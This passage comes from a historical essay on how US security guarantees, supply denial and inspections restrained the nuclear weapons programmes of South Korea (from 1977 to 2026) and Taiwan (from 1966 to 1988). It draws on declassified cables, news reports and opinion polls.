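In 1978, while Carter's plan was still in force, the two governments created the Combined Forces Command, whose American commander had operational control of South Korean forces in peace and war. An attack from the North would therefore involve the United States from the start, whatever the size of the American garrison. Hayes and Moon call the command an important factor in Park's retreat from the bomb. But Park had suspended Project 890 more than a year earlier, so the command can at most help explain why he did not restart it.

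Carter withdrew another 500 soldiers in November 1978 and suspended the rest of the withdrawal in 1979, pending a review of South Korea's defence needs. According to Hayes and Moon, American officials had been working to reverse the policy for broader strategic reasons, not to stop a Korean bomb. If so, the nuclear talk of 1977 gained Park little. But a CIA memorandum from August 1977 shows that officials had weighed the danger of a Korean bomb, and it probably played some part in their arguments.

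Han thinks the suspension left South Korea with no credible reason to continue its nuclear research. Its interest in missiles continued, however. In August 1979 Congressman Anthony Beilenson wrote to the secretary of state alleging that South Korea had obtained, from firms near Los Angeles, drawings and some assembly equipment for the Atlas Centaur, an American rocket with a range of about 8,000 kilometres. Nobody has established what the State Department did in response.

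On 26 October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot Park dead. The usual explanation is a rivalry between the killer and Park's chief bodyguard. There is also a rumour in South Korea that the CIA was behind the killing because it wanted to end Park's nuclear ambitions. This is implausible, because the agency's assessment of those ambitions sixteen months earlier was fairly relaxed.

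### Chun and Reagan

Chun Doo-hwan, the general who then seized power, cut back the institutes that had worked on the bomb and the missile. Han writes that Chun closed KAERI in September 1980, that the science ministry renamed it three months later without the word "Atomic", and that the defence agency dismissed a third of its missile staff in 1981. Hayes and Moon date the reduction and renaming of KAERI to 1981. If Han is right, the cuts began while Carter was still in office and before Reagan won the election in November 1980, when Chun could not yet count on any new American guarantee.

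Most historians describe a bargain in which Chun gave up the remains of the programme in return for recognition from Reagan. The documents for their meeting of 2 February 1981 support parts of this. Reagan told Chun that he would withdraw no troops and would deal with North Korea only in coordination with Seoul. In the State Department's talking paper, officials advised raising non-proliferation with Chun and recalled that the United States had "clear understandings" with Park on it. Alexander Haig, the new secretary of state, promised Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong, who had rejected the American demand in 1975, that the United States would keep its nuclear weapons in Korea, and stressed the need for continued cooperation on non-proliferation. The next day Haig told Chun that he could rely on the United States for nuclear supplies and technology.

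In the bargain that is on record, Chun would spare the life of Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader under sentence of death, and Reagan would invite Chun to Washington. Richard Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, negotiated with one of Chun's generals until 2 January 1981. The National Security Archive's account of these talks does not mention any offer to cut the nuclear institutes.

The evidence for a nuclear bargain is indirect. Roh Tae-woo, Chun's successor, wrote in his memoirs that Chun told him he had stopped the nuclear and missile programmes by dismissing the people who worked on them. This confirms what Chun did but doesn't show what he received in return. Han attributes the cuts to Chun's wish to win American support after his coup and, in part, to ease American concerns about the programmes. In *This Year as a Turning Point for Defense Industry*, the defence editor Kim Min-wook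 gives similar reasons for Chun's caution over missiles and adds Reagan's promise of firm security guarantees.

Chun very probably expected to be rewarded. But he needed legitimacy as well as protection, because his troops had killed protesters at Kwangju in May 1980 and he had little support abroad. Both a better guarantee and his weak domestic position gave him reason to give up the weapons programme, and the 1981 meeting is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

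### Two awkward pieces of evidence

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the removal of all American tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, which was half of what Carter had planned. This time South Korea responded by giving up more. In November it promised not to make or possess nuclear weapons and renounced reprocessing and enrichment, even for civilian purposes. The two Koreas then signed a joint declaration with the same prohibitions, which took effect in February 1992. Han observes that the declaration had no inspection provisions to enforce it, and that North Korea broke it while South Korea complied.

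The main difference between 1977 and 1991 is that in 1991 the American troops stayed. Hayes and Moon also argue that the United States strengthened its conventional forces there as the nuclear weapons left. South Koreans had another reason to be generous, because they hoped the declaration would bind North Korea. Still, 1991 suggests that a guarantee can remain effective after the protector removes its nuclear weapons from the country, as long as its soldiers remain in the way of an attack.

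The second piece of evidence emerged in 2004, when South Korea brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force and had to declare more of its nuclear research. It disclosed that KAERI scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it close to weapons grade, and that researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. A weapon needs kilograms of either material. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern at the failure to report the work, but noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the work was continuing. It did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council.

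Wikipedia's *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction* describes the experiments as illegal and weapons-related, which goes further than the IAEA did. Scientists with good equipment may have done them out of curiosity. Their dates are hard to explain by changes in the US security guarantee. The plutonium work came soon after Chun's cuts, and the laser work came when nobody in Washington was proposing to leave South Korea. Either the researchers' interest did not depend on the alliance, or the leadership's restraint did not reach every laboratory.

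### The Washington Declaration and the polls

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and later built missiles that could reach the United States. This gave South Koreans a new reason to doubt, as Park had, that the United States would defend them, since an American president who did so might now risk a nuclear attack on an American city. Presidents Joe Biden and Yoon Suk Yeol responded in April 2023 with the Washington Declaration. The United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning through a new Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

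Opinion polls give a rough measure of the effect. The East Asia Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, asks whether people support South Korea possessing nuclear weapons "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists". According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026), the answers were:

| Year | Support for a South Korean bomb |
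|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% |
| 2023, after the Washington Declaration | 58.5% |
| 2024 | 71.4% |
| 2025 | 67.5% |
| July 2026 | 69.1% |

The 11-point fall in 2023 is the largest in the series and the clearest sign that a stronger guarantee can reduce demand for a bomb, but it was fully reversed within a year. The newspaper links the rebound to closer ties between North Korea and Russia, so the threat may have grown faster than the reassurance.

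Gallup Korea asked a simpler question in late August 2026, whether South Korea should possess nuclear weapons independently, and 65 per cent of 1,001 adults agreed. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports that 55 per cent did not think North Korea might actually start a war, and that 58 per cent of this group still wanted the bomb. Many supporters, then, want a South Korean bomb for reasons other than an expected invasion, perhaps status or independence, and no American promise would fully satisfy them.

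As reported, neither question mentioned sanctions, the loss of American troops or the cost of a programme. The institute's wording also encourages people to agree by assuming that the threat continues. These polls probably measure approval of the idea more than willingness to accept these consequences.

An American survey, reported in Yuanyue Dang's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026), found that support for nuclear weapons in South Korea or Japan could rise quickly if the other country went nuclear first.

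### Submarines, enrichment and reprocessing

In 2025 the United States began to offer South Korea the kind of nuclear technology it had withheld in the 1970s. President Donald Trump met President Lee Jae Myung that October. In a joint fact sheet published in November, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and promised to cooperate, "including avenues to source fuel". Trump also backed South Korea's wish to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel for civilian purposes. In 1975 Habib and Lord had offered enrichment and reprocessing as services, to keep the plants out of South Korea.

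The submarines would carry conventional weapons and burn uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. Seoul plans to launch the first in the mid-2030s. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026), officials want to obtain the fuel under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which allows military nuclear cooperation, to avoid reopening the civilian nuclear agreement. They cite the American and British arrangement to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines as a precedent.

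The programme also needs the IAEA's cooperation. Article 14 of South Korea's safeguards agreement allows the government to take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection for a military use other than weapons, once it has settled the arrangements with the agency. Seoul gave notice in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations. In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, welcomed South Korea's commitment to its non-proliferation obligations (The Korea Times, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026).

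The talks with Washington have gone less well. Delegations met in Seoul in June 2026 to discuss submarines, enrichment and reprocessing together, but a second round planned for July had not taken place by early November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project*. South Korea's arms procurement agency approved the acquisition strategy for the submarine anyway on 6 November. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress three days earlier, and four Democratic senators had written to Trump in January that giving South Korea potential nuclear capabilities could undermine American non-proliferation policy.

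Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, warned in June that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee Hyo-jin, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, 2026). This gives Seoul a reason to keep such talk quiet while the submarine deal is pending, as long as South Koreans expect Washington to deliver. But if Washington does deliver enrichment and reprocessing, the plants that reward South Korea's restraint would also let it build nuclear weapons sooner if it later changed its mind.

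### A weaker guarantee and a restrained government

In August 2026 Trump ordered a substantial cut in the annual joint military exercises. He cited their cost, the hostile signal he thought they sent, and his good relationship with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The Tribune's *No troop dispatch* reports that he also complained that South Korea had declined to join the United States against Iran's nuclear programme. His administration had also floated withdrawing some troops, so the guarantee looked less certain than at any time since Carter's presidency.

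The American public's support for defending South Korea is steadier than the president's. The Korea Economic Institute of America, a research body in Washington, polled 1,207 American adults in August and September 2026. It found that 71 per cent supported using American forces to defend South Korea if the North invaded, and the same share opposed a South Korean bomb. The submarines had the support of 58 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed*.

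Lee wants to loosen one of the ties that reassured Park. He has promised to take back wartime control of South Korean forces from the Americans before his term ends in 2030, and the two governments disagree over it. Control by an American commander made American involvement in a war automatic, so Lee is asking for more independence when the United States may already be losing interest in defending South Korea.

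Lee's government has not responded to the cut in exercises by moving towards a bomb. At a press conference in June, two months before the cut, Lee said that South Korea could not pursue nuclear weapons. He argued that Japan and Taiwan would follow, and that South Korea's export-dependent economy could not survive the sanctions. Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation* quotes him as saying, "We simply cannot afford to become like North Korea." At the United Nations in September, he planned to call on North Korea to freeze, then reduce, then dismantle its arsenal.

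Neither of Lee's reasons depends on American protection. This may be why a weaker guarantee has changed so little in 2026, whereas in 1977 it was enough to put the missile engineers back to work. Park ran a poorer country whose reactors relied on American loans, but unlike Lee, he could ignore his voters. Support for a South Korean bomb is stronger among supporters of the party most likely to replace Lee's. In the August Gallup poll, 78 per cent of those who backed the main opposition party wanted one, against 60 per cent of those who backed his own.

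## Taiwan, 1966 to 1988: repeated promises, American inspectors and an informant

Taiwan lost its American security guarantee altogether, whereas South Korea's weakened and then recovered. The United States stopped recognising Taiwan's government in January 1979, and their defence treaty ended a year later. Yet in 1988 American officials got Taiwan to shut down the reactor its weapons programme depended on.

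Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war, and from 1949 their government, the Republic of China, controlled little more than Taiwan. The communist government on the mainland meant to take the island. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* cites a CIA estimate that links this test directly to the founding of the Chungshan Institute, the military research organisation that first housed Taiwan's nuclear weapons work. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* describes the worry in Taipei that the United States might hesitate to defend Taiwan once China could strike back.

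### Two institutes and a Canadian reactor

Burr's *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999) collects the earliest American reports. In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts in the security bureaucracy, told the American embassy that Chiang himself was driving the weapons project. A vice-minister of defence, General T'ang Chun-po, thought it impractical, but Chiang insisted. Taiwan had already tried and failed to get nuclear materials from Israel. In their 1998 history of the programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, David Albright and Corey Gay describe a $140 million plan that included reactors from Siemens of West Germany.

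The embassy doubted that the Siemens reactor was unrelated to weapons, and in February 1967 it recommended blocking the sale. The State Department refused because its officials thought possible weapons research did not matter as long as the contract included IAEA safeguards. The sale fell through anyway, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Ta-You Wu, persuaded him that the military's plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States. The prospect of American anger therefore restrained the programme before any American official had expressed it.

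Wu could not stop the work completely. In 1969 Canada sold a 40-megawatt research reactor, under safeguards, to the military-controlled Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER). It was the same model as the reactor that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The Taiwan Research Reactor started up in April 1973. The embassy learned that an admiral controlled it directly, that the military treated it as a secret, and that people had begun to remark that it had no research programme.

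INER also built a plant to make uranium fuel, a plutonium chemistry laboratory and a small reprocessing facility called the "hot lab", using equipment from the United States, France, West Germany and elsewhere. The fuel plant could make twice as much fuel as the reactor needed. According to Taipei Times (1999), Taiwan also bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974. Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's atomic energy council, told the Americans that the hot lab would separate about 300 grams of plutonium a year, while the embassy had heard it would be a few grams. Either amount was far too little for a bomb, so the hot lab was mainly useful for learning how to reprocess.

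### What American analysts expected in 1972

President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the Taiwanese government had to wonder how long its treaty with the United States would last. That November, at the State Department's request, the CIA produced a special national intelligence estimate on Taiwan's nuclear programme. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) published it alongside later diplomatic cables. The analysts believed that Taiwan wanted, for the moment, to be able to build and test a bomb. They thought it could do so by 1976, as Taipei Times reports, but would probably not have a weapon it could deliver before 1978. The Canadian reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

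The analysts doubted that Taiwan would test a device or build a stockpile, because a bomb might provoke China instead of deterring it and could alienate Japan and the United States. They thought Taiwan's leaders would study any step that endangered American protection at length before taking it. Their prediction of a latent programme proved mostly right over the next fifteen years.

The State Department's intelligence bureau was more cautious. In April 1973 it found that Taiwan had no plans "at present" to develop nuclear weapons systematically, though it might decide to do so later. The department's scientists admitted that the lack of hard evidence did not prove Taiwan had no intention of building a weapon. They also noted that the reactor's plutonium could not be used in weapons without reprocessing, and American diplomacy concentrated on that step.

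### 1973: a German plant and a study team

In November 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with a German firm. By January the Americans had heard that Taiwan had already signed a contract with the firm, Uhde, and that the plant could handle 50 tonnes of fuel a year, although Cheng had called it small-scale. American ambassadors protested in Taipei, Bonn and Brussels. They offered to support reprocessing Taiwan's fuel abroad, and warned that even a small plant at home could endanger its nuclear power industry.

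The Americans also argued that a reprocessing plant could leave Taiwan's reactors without international safeguards. Beijing had taken over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the IAEA was under pressure to end its remaining contacts with Taiwan. The plant would need constant, conspicuous inspection, which might force the agency to leave the island. An American atomic energy official warned Cheng that losing the safeguards could harm the entire power programme.

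West Germany's foreign ministry opposed the sale for the same reasons as Washington, despite the commercial interests involved. On 7 February 1973 the American embassy in Bonn reported that Uhde had withdrawn under the ministry's pressure. The next day Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan told the American ambassador that Taiwan had decided against buying a plant. Burr leaves open whether the German withdrawal decided the matter, but it at least meant that Taiwan gave up little by promising not to buy.

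By October American officials had learned that Taiwan was in touch with Belgian and French companies about another plant. They sent a study team from the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which toured the nuclear sites and met ministers in November. The team told Shen it had picked up hints that some people in Taiwan's government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open. It wanted Taiwan to remove any ambiguity about its purposes and warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk if it did not. Shen replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of a reprocessing plant.

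William Gleysteen, the deputy head of the American embassy and a member of the team, did not fully trust the promise and could not rule out that some Taiwanese would push the country towards weapons work. He advised Washington to go straight to Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and then premier, if suspicious signs returned.

In the summer of 1974 the United States removed its own nuclear weapons from Taiwan, as part of a reduction in forces it had promised Beijing. A CIA report that autumn concluded that "Taipei conducts its small nuclear program with a weapon option clearly in mind". The analysts thought Taiwan could make a device in about five years.

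### 1976: the pledge to stop reprocessing

In the summer of 1976 American embassies in Europe saw signs that Taiwan was again negotiating for reprocessing technology. At about the same time Rudolf Rometsch, the head of safeguards at the IAEA, inspected the Taiwan Research Reactor and related facilities, and his findings raised concern about secret reprocessing work at INER. The *Washington Post* reported on 29 August that Taiwan seemed to be reprocessing already. Rometsch said he had told its reporter only that reprocessing might eventually take place at a pilot plant there. Shen called the press stories "wild reports", but he worded his denial of reprocessing carefully.

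The State Department now believed it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort at INER to acquire reprocessing technology. In September Ambassador Leonard Unger delivered a formal diplomatic protest insisting that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. His main leverage was that the United States was the principal supplier of enriched uranium for Taiwan's power reactors. On 12 September Taiwan's government answered that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". When Unger met Chiang, Chiang was evasive at first but then gave a specific assurance that he would discontinue the pilot plant. The cabinet repeated publicly that Taiwan would neither develop nuclear weapons nor seek reprocessing technology.

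This pledge ruled out all work related to reprocessing, whereas the one in 1973 had ruled out only the purchase of a plant. American officials still doubted it. The State Department had told Unger in advance not to express satisfaction with any assurance he received. In October Unger told Chiang that the monitoring would continue, and Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to come to Taiwan and "work anywhere in the nuclear field". Unger thought resident experts might look like a criticism of the IAEA's inspectors, and suggested periodic visits by American teams instead.

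Chiang may have made the offer because he had nothing to hide, but he also had other reasons to want American scientists living at INER. Taiwan was short of expertise and signs of American commitment, and the scientists would have brought both. He repeated the offer in 1978.

### 1977: an unguarded exit and a new research programme

The State Department had learned by early January 1977, less than four months after the pledge, that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. Vice Foreign Minister Frederick Chien seemed bewildered when Unger told him, and promised to look into it. An American team then inspected INER and explained that Washington was becoming more restrictive about some kinds of nuclear research. According to the embassy's cable, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Unger thought the team's report confirmed that INER was acting on an apparent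 decision to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive.

In March an official, probably an IAEA inspector, told a member of the American team about an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Someone could have taken used fuel out through it without the inspectors knowing. The inspectors blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation more than any flaw in the safeguards. A later article in The Diplomat describes this as the detection of attempts to use the fuel outside the reactor. The documents Burr published support only a suspicion, because the inspectors had found no diversion.

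On 26 March the State Department instructed Unger to tell Chiang that much of INER's work had "far greater relevance to a nuclear explosive research program" than to nuclear power. Taiwan was to:

- put all its present and future nuclear facilities and material under its cooperation agreement with the United States
- end work leading to weapons-usable material, including enrichment and heavy water production
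- suspend the research reactor
- hand all its plutonium to the United States
- avoid any work that the United States, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

The last condition gave another government a veto over what Taiwanese scientists could study. Burr mentions no explicit threat in the instructions, but Taiwan was seeking American licences for its power reactors at the time. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) reports that the Americans also supplied a draft of the reply they wanted from Chiang.

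Chiang gave way in April. By early May Taiwan had cancelled its deal with the Dutch firm, closed the hot lab and shut the reactor, and Unger reported an "honest, albeit reluctant" effort to comply. Only a few people at INER knew the real reason for the shutdown, and the rest heard that it was routine maintenance. Unger had heard rumours of discontent among nuclear officials, so he suggested favouring Cheng, whom he regarded as one of the moderates, during Cheng's visit to Washington.

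An American technical team checked the changes at the end of May and found its hosts "extremely desirous" of complying. But the embassy warned against complacency because Taiwan's underlying fears would still lead some people to argue for a bomb.

The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), a cable sent that December, set the terms for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would ship all the used fuel to a site the United States chose. Until then, the IAEA would watch the transfer of fuel from the cooling pond to dry storage and seal each storage place, so that the pond never held more than a quarter of a reactor core's fuel. The reactor could burn natural uranium for up to two more years while scientists studied converting it to low-enriched fuel. The United States would have "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility on the island.

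### 1978: lasers at the Chungshan Institute

In March 1978 President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which let the government suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards or its nuclear agreement with the United States. In July another American team visited Taiwan and shifted its focus from INER to the Chungshan Institute. The institute's director, General Tang, had not wanted the visit and disagreed with his government's statements against nuclear weapons. The team found research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, and could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

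Secretary of State Cyrus Vance put the threat in a letter to Chiang, who had become president that year (State Department, *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit*, 1978). Vance wrote that the laser work had raised serious doubts about whether the United States could keep exporting nuclear goods to Taiwan, and specifically about licences for more power reactors. Another such case would have "drastic" consequences, he warned, and Washington would have to consider ending nuclear exports. He wanted an assurance that nobody would work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water technology at INER, the Chungshan Institute or any other facility, in Taiwan or abroad.

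The evidence was weaker than in 1977. Vance accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately tried to get round the earlier agreement, and his officials admitted that some laser research fell into a grey area. They were annoyed that, after 15 months, INER had still not found another use for a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal. The Americans were now so suspicious that they made a sharper threat over ambiguous research than they had made two years before over negotiations for a reprocessing plant.

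Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang told him the United States "should take the President's word", and that it used Taiwan's vulnerability and the two countries' "unique relationship" to treat his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He refused to discuss Vance's letter and said the Americans should take nuclear matters to the foreign ministry from then on.

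Within a week Chiang had given Vance most of what he wanted, writing that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production and "has no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". State Department officials found the letter "highly reassuring". A briefing for the American nuclear regulator concluded that there was no evidence of a weapons programme, but still recommended close scrutiny of some INER projects.

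### 1979 and 1980: the treaty ends and the inspections continue

On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing from 1 January. The 1954 treaty, which committed the United States to help defend Taiwan, would end a year later. Unger had expected to be the last American ambassador, but according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time* (2016) the announcement still came as a surprise. Chiang called it a "great setback to human freedom and democratic institutions", and protesters threw stones and eggs at the embassy.

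American influence over Taiwan's nuclear work did not collapse, though some Taiwanese officials thought it should. This suggests that the influence had not come from the treaty. At a defence symposium reported by the embassy in January 1979, a senior official argued for developing nuclear weapons and said that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting strongly opposed him. When an American team inspected INER in May, it found the staff "highly cooperative" and saw no suspicious research.

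One reason is that the threats on record concerned nuclear exports, not the treaty. Taiwan still needed American reactors and fuel in 1980, when officials in Taipei and Washington were discussing export licences for INER and conditions for West German firms that wanted to join Taiwan's reactor projects. The inspections did not depend on the treaty either, because they were based on the nuclear cooperation agreement and the secret notes of 1977. A week after Carter's announcement, a State Department lawyer circulated a draft assurance to go with a new nuclear agreement. In it, Taiwan would accept that it was still bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the secret understandings of 1976 to 1978.

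Taiwan was also more dependent on the United States once it had no treaty. Carter signed the Taiwan Relations Act on 10 April 1979. Under the act, the United States promised to sell Taiwan the arms it needs to defend itself, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. The act also created the American Institute in Taiwan, a nominally private office that took over the embassy's work. The act does not oblige the United States to fight, so Taiwan now had a security assurance and a promise of arms sales. According to iono.fm's *US releases declassified diplomatic cables on arms pledges to Taiwan*, the Reagan administration later made any reduction in arms sales depend on China's commitment to a peaceful settlement. An administration could delay or refuse a sale, and Taiwan had no other protector.

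The nuclear relationship continued on the same unofficial basis. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, records that its commissioners visited Taipei in the early 1990s as consultants to the institute.

American influence had limits, as the slow progress on converting the research reactor shows. In 1977 the Americans had allowed it to burn natural uranium for two more years. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* shows that in October 1980 INER's experts rejected an American conversion plan and proposed a partial one. The first written agreement on a plan came in June 1982. Titles of documents released by ISCAP (2014), the American panel that hears declassification appeals, show that officials were still discussing conversion in December 1987. Some of the delay was probably about cost, since Canada and the United States were also arguing over who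 should pay to move the fuel. But Taiwan kept a reactor well suited to making plutonium for weapons for ten years after the 1977 confrontation.

It is hard to tell how much losing the treaty increased Taiwan's wish for a bomb. The Dutch negotiations, the unguarded exit and the laser research all came before 1979, while the treaty was still in force, and the next known violation came about seven years after it ended. Taiwan's leaders had probably trusted American protection less since Nixon's visit to Beijing.

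### Chang Hsien-yi and the events of January 1988

Chang Hsien-yi joined the Chungshan Institute as an army captain in 1967, a year after the programme started. In an interview published by CNN in 2025 (Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*), Chang says that students sent to the United States all knew they were there to learn skills for making weapons. He studied at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and later earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering. He returned to Taiwan in 1977, the year of the forced changes at INER, and later led the institute's development of computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions.

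These codes are hard to reconcile with the American inspectors' confidence. Inspectors could see a fuel pond or a plutonium laboratory, but a computer code could pass for ordinary reactor physics. Albright told Cheung that Taiwan's civilian cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that American officials did not know how to break through them.

The CIA approached Chang again in 1980, while he was visiting the United States, and gave him a lie-detector test to check that he was not a double agent. He became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as Mark in safe houses around Taipei, where he described recent projects at INER, checked intelligence from other sources and handed over photographs of documents. He says he feared a war with China and believed Deng Xiaoping's warning that Beijing would respond with force to a Taiwanese bomb. The Chernobyl accident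 in 1986 made him more certain that the programme had to stop.

By 1987 INER had begun building another reprocessing facility, in breach of the promises of 1976, 1977 and 1978. In January 1988 the CIA took Chang, by then INER's deputy director, out of Taiwan with his wife and three children. The Diplomat reports that American officials feared that his information had become so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could identify him, and that a prosecution would embarrass both governments. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. The Reagan administration put its demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui, a reformer who had been in office for only days or weeks.

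American officials visited INER soon after Chang disappeared and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material such as used fuel. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. The Americans insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell, close the Taiwan Research Reactor permanently, and have Lee sign a memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Under American supervision, workers removed the reactor's heavy water and used fuel. ISCAP's list dates the heavy water shipments to about May and June.

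In March, Taiwanese newspapers learned of Chang's disappearance and the defence minister confirmed that there was a warrant for his arrest, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1988). Ten days later the Los Angeles Times relayed a *New York Times* report that American pressure had stopped work on a secret plutonium plant. The Taiwanese government continued to deny that it had planned to make nuclear weapons.

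Many people in Taiwan have not forgiven Chang. Alexander Huang, a strategist at Tamkang University, told Cheung that Chang was a traitor, because a bomb would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. Albright argues that a bomb would have raised the risk of a Chinese attack and might have led Washington to reduce its support. Albright's argument seems stronger for the 1980s, when China could have struck a small programme before it produced anything usable.

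### How close Taiwan came

The estimates of how soon Taiwan could build a nuclear device range from years to months. An early State Department record, apparently from 1971, put the minimum at five years, with a much longer time likely because Taiwan's research was poorly organised. The 1972 estimate gave 1976 as the earliest date for a first test, and the CIA's 1974 report gave about 1979 as the date for a device. None of these predictions came true, in part because American and German officials blocked Taiwan's attempt to buy a reprocessing plant.

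The shortest estimate comes from *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* by Albright and Andrea Stricker, which draws on declassified documents and interviews with Chang. According to The Diplomat's summary, Taiwan wanted to be able to build a device within a few months of deciding to, too quickly for either Beijing or Washington to stop it. Chang likewise describes an effort to be able to make weapons quickly without building a stockpile, but he gives Cheung no figure in months or years. Cheung writes that, according to proliferation experts, the programme was near completion.

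These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The analysts of the 1970s counted from the present to a finished device, including the time needed to acquire a source of plutonium. Albright and Stricker's estimate of a few months starts from a decision to build, once Taiwan had its material, know-how and equipment ready. In January 1988 Taiwan had an unfinished facility and no separated plutonium, so it was probably more than a few months from a weapon. A former Taiwanese military chief claimed that Taiwan had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction by about that time, which any working reactor does.

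The later estimates also had better sources. Analysts in 1972 had to judge from purchases and rumours, while Albright and Stricker could ask Chang, who had supervised the computer simulations. But Chang's evidence is biased, because he gave up his career and his country to stop the programme and so has a strong reason to believe that it was close to success.

### What suppliers refused, delivered and took back

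Supply denial was more persistent in Taiwan than in South Korea, but it started later than it could have. The United States let the Siemens sale go ahead in 1967, and there is no record of a serious American objection to the Canadian reactor, which reached Taiwan under safeguards. From 1969, American officials concentrated on reprocessing.

| Date | Supplier | What Taiwan wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
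| by 1966 | Israel | Nuclear materials | No sale |
| 1966–67 | West Germany (Siemens) | Heavy water reactor | Washington would not block it; Taiwan dropped it |
| 1969 | United States | Reprocessing plant | Nixon administration vetoed it |
| 1969 | Canada | Research reactor | Delivered |
| by 1972 | France | Reprocessing plant | No sale, because of the price or pressure from Beijing |
| 1972–73 | West Germany (Uhde) | Reprocessing plant | Foreign ministry made the firm withdraw |
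| 1972–74 | South Africa | Uranium | Delivered |
| 1976–77 | Netherlands | Reprocessing technology | Taiwan cancelled under American pressure |

Together, these refusals kept Taiwan from getting a commercial reprocessing plant. But by 1987 they could do little to stop it from building a small one, because INER could buy ordinary laboratory equipment and had trained its own chemists.

Supply denial also meant removing material already in Taiwan. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, the United States demanded the return of separated plutonium it had supplied and tried to have the reactor's used fuel shipped to America. Each fuel shipment reduced the amount of plutonium Taiwan could have extracted quickly. But the shipments were still behind schedule in October 1987, so Taiwan would have had used fuel to process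 in the hot cell.

### Why each promise needed watching

Burr attributes the American success mainly to Taiwan's dependence on the United States for its security. He also thinks that secrecy helped, because it let Chiang give way without worrying about public opinion, and that fear of angering Beijing may have restrained Taiwan. These conditions explain why Chiang kept making promises, but not why his scientists kept finding ways around them.

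Some of the gaps were in the promises themselves. In 1973 Shen gave up the idea of acquiring a reprocessing plant, but INER then sought the technology to build one. Chiang's 1976 pledge covered only reprocessing. The 1977 agreement added enrichment, but in 1978 the Chungshan Institute was doing laser research that Taiwan could describe as permitted. That September Vance closed most of the remaining gaps by naming both institutes and every other facility. The hot cell built in the late 1980s therefore clearly violated Taiwan's promises.

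Nobody has established how much Chiang knew. American officials generally assumed that some scientists and officers wanted a bomb more than the leadership did, and General Tang's open disagreement with government policy supports this view. But Chiang tried to obscure the pilot plant when Unger asked about it. In early 1977 he said that Taiwan had a nuclear weapons capability but did not intend to produce weapons, and dropped the phrase after the Americans complained. If he wanted to keep the option of a bomb without ordering one, he had good reason not to control his laboratories too closely.

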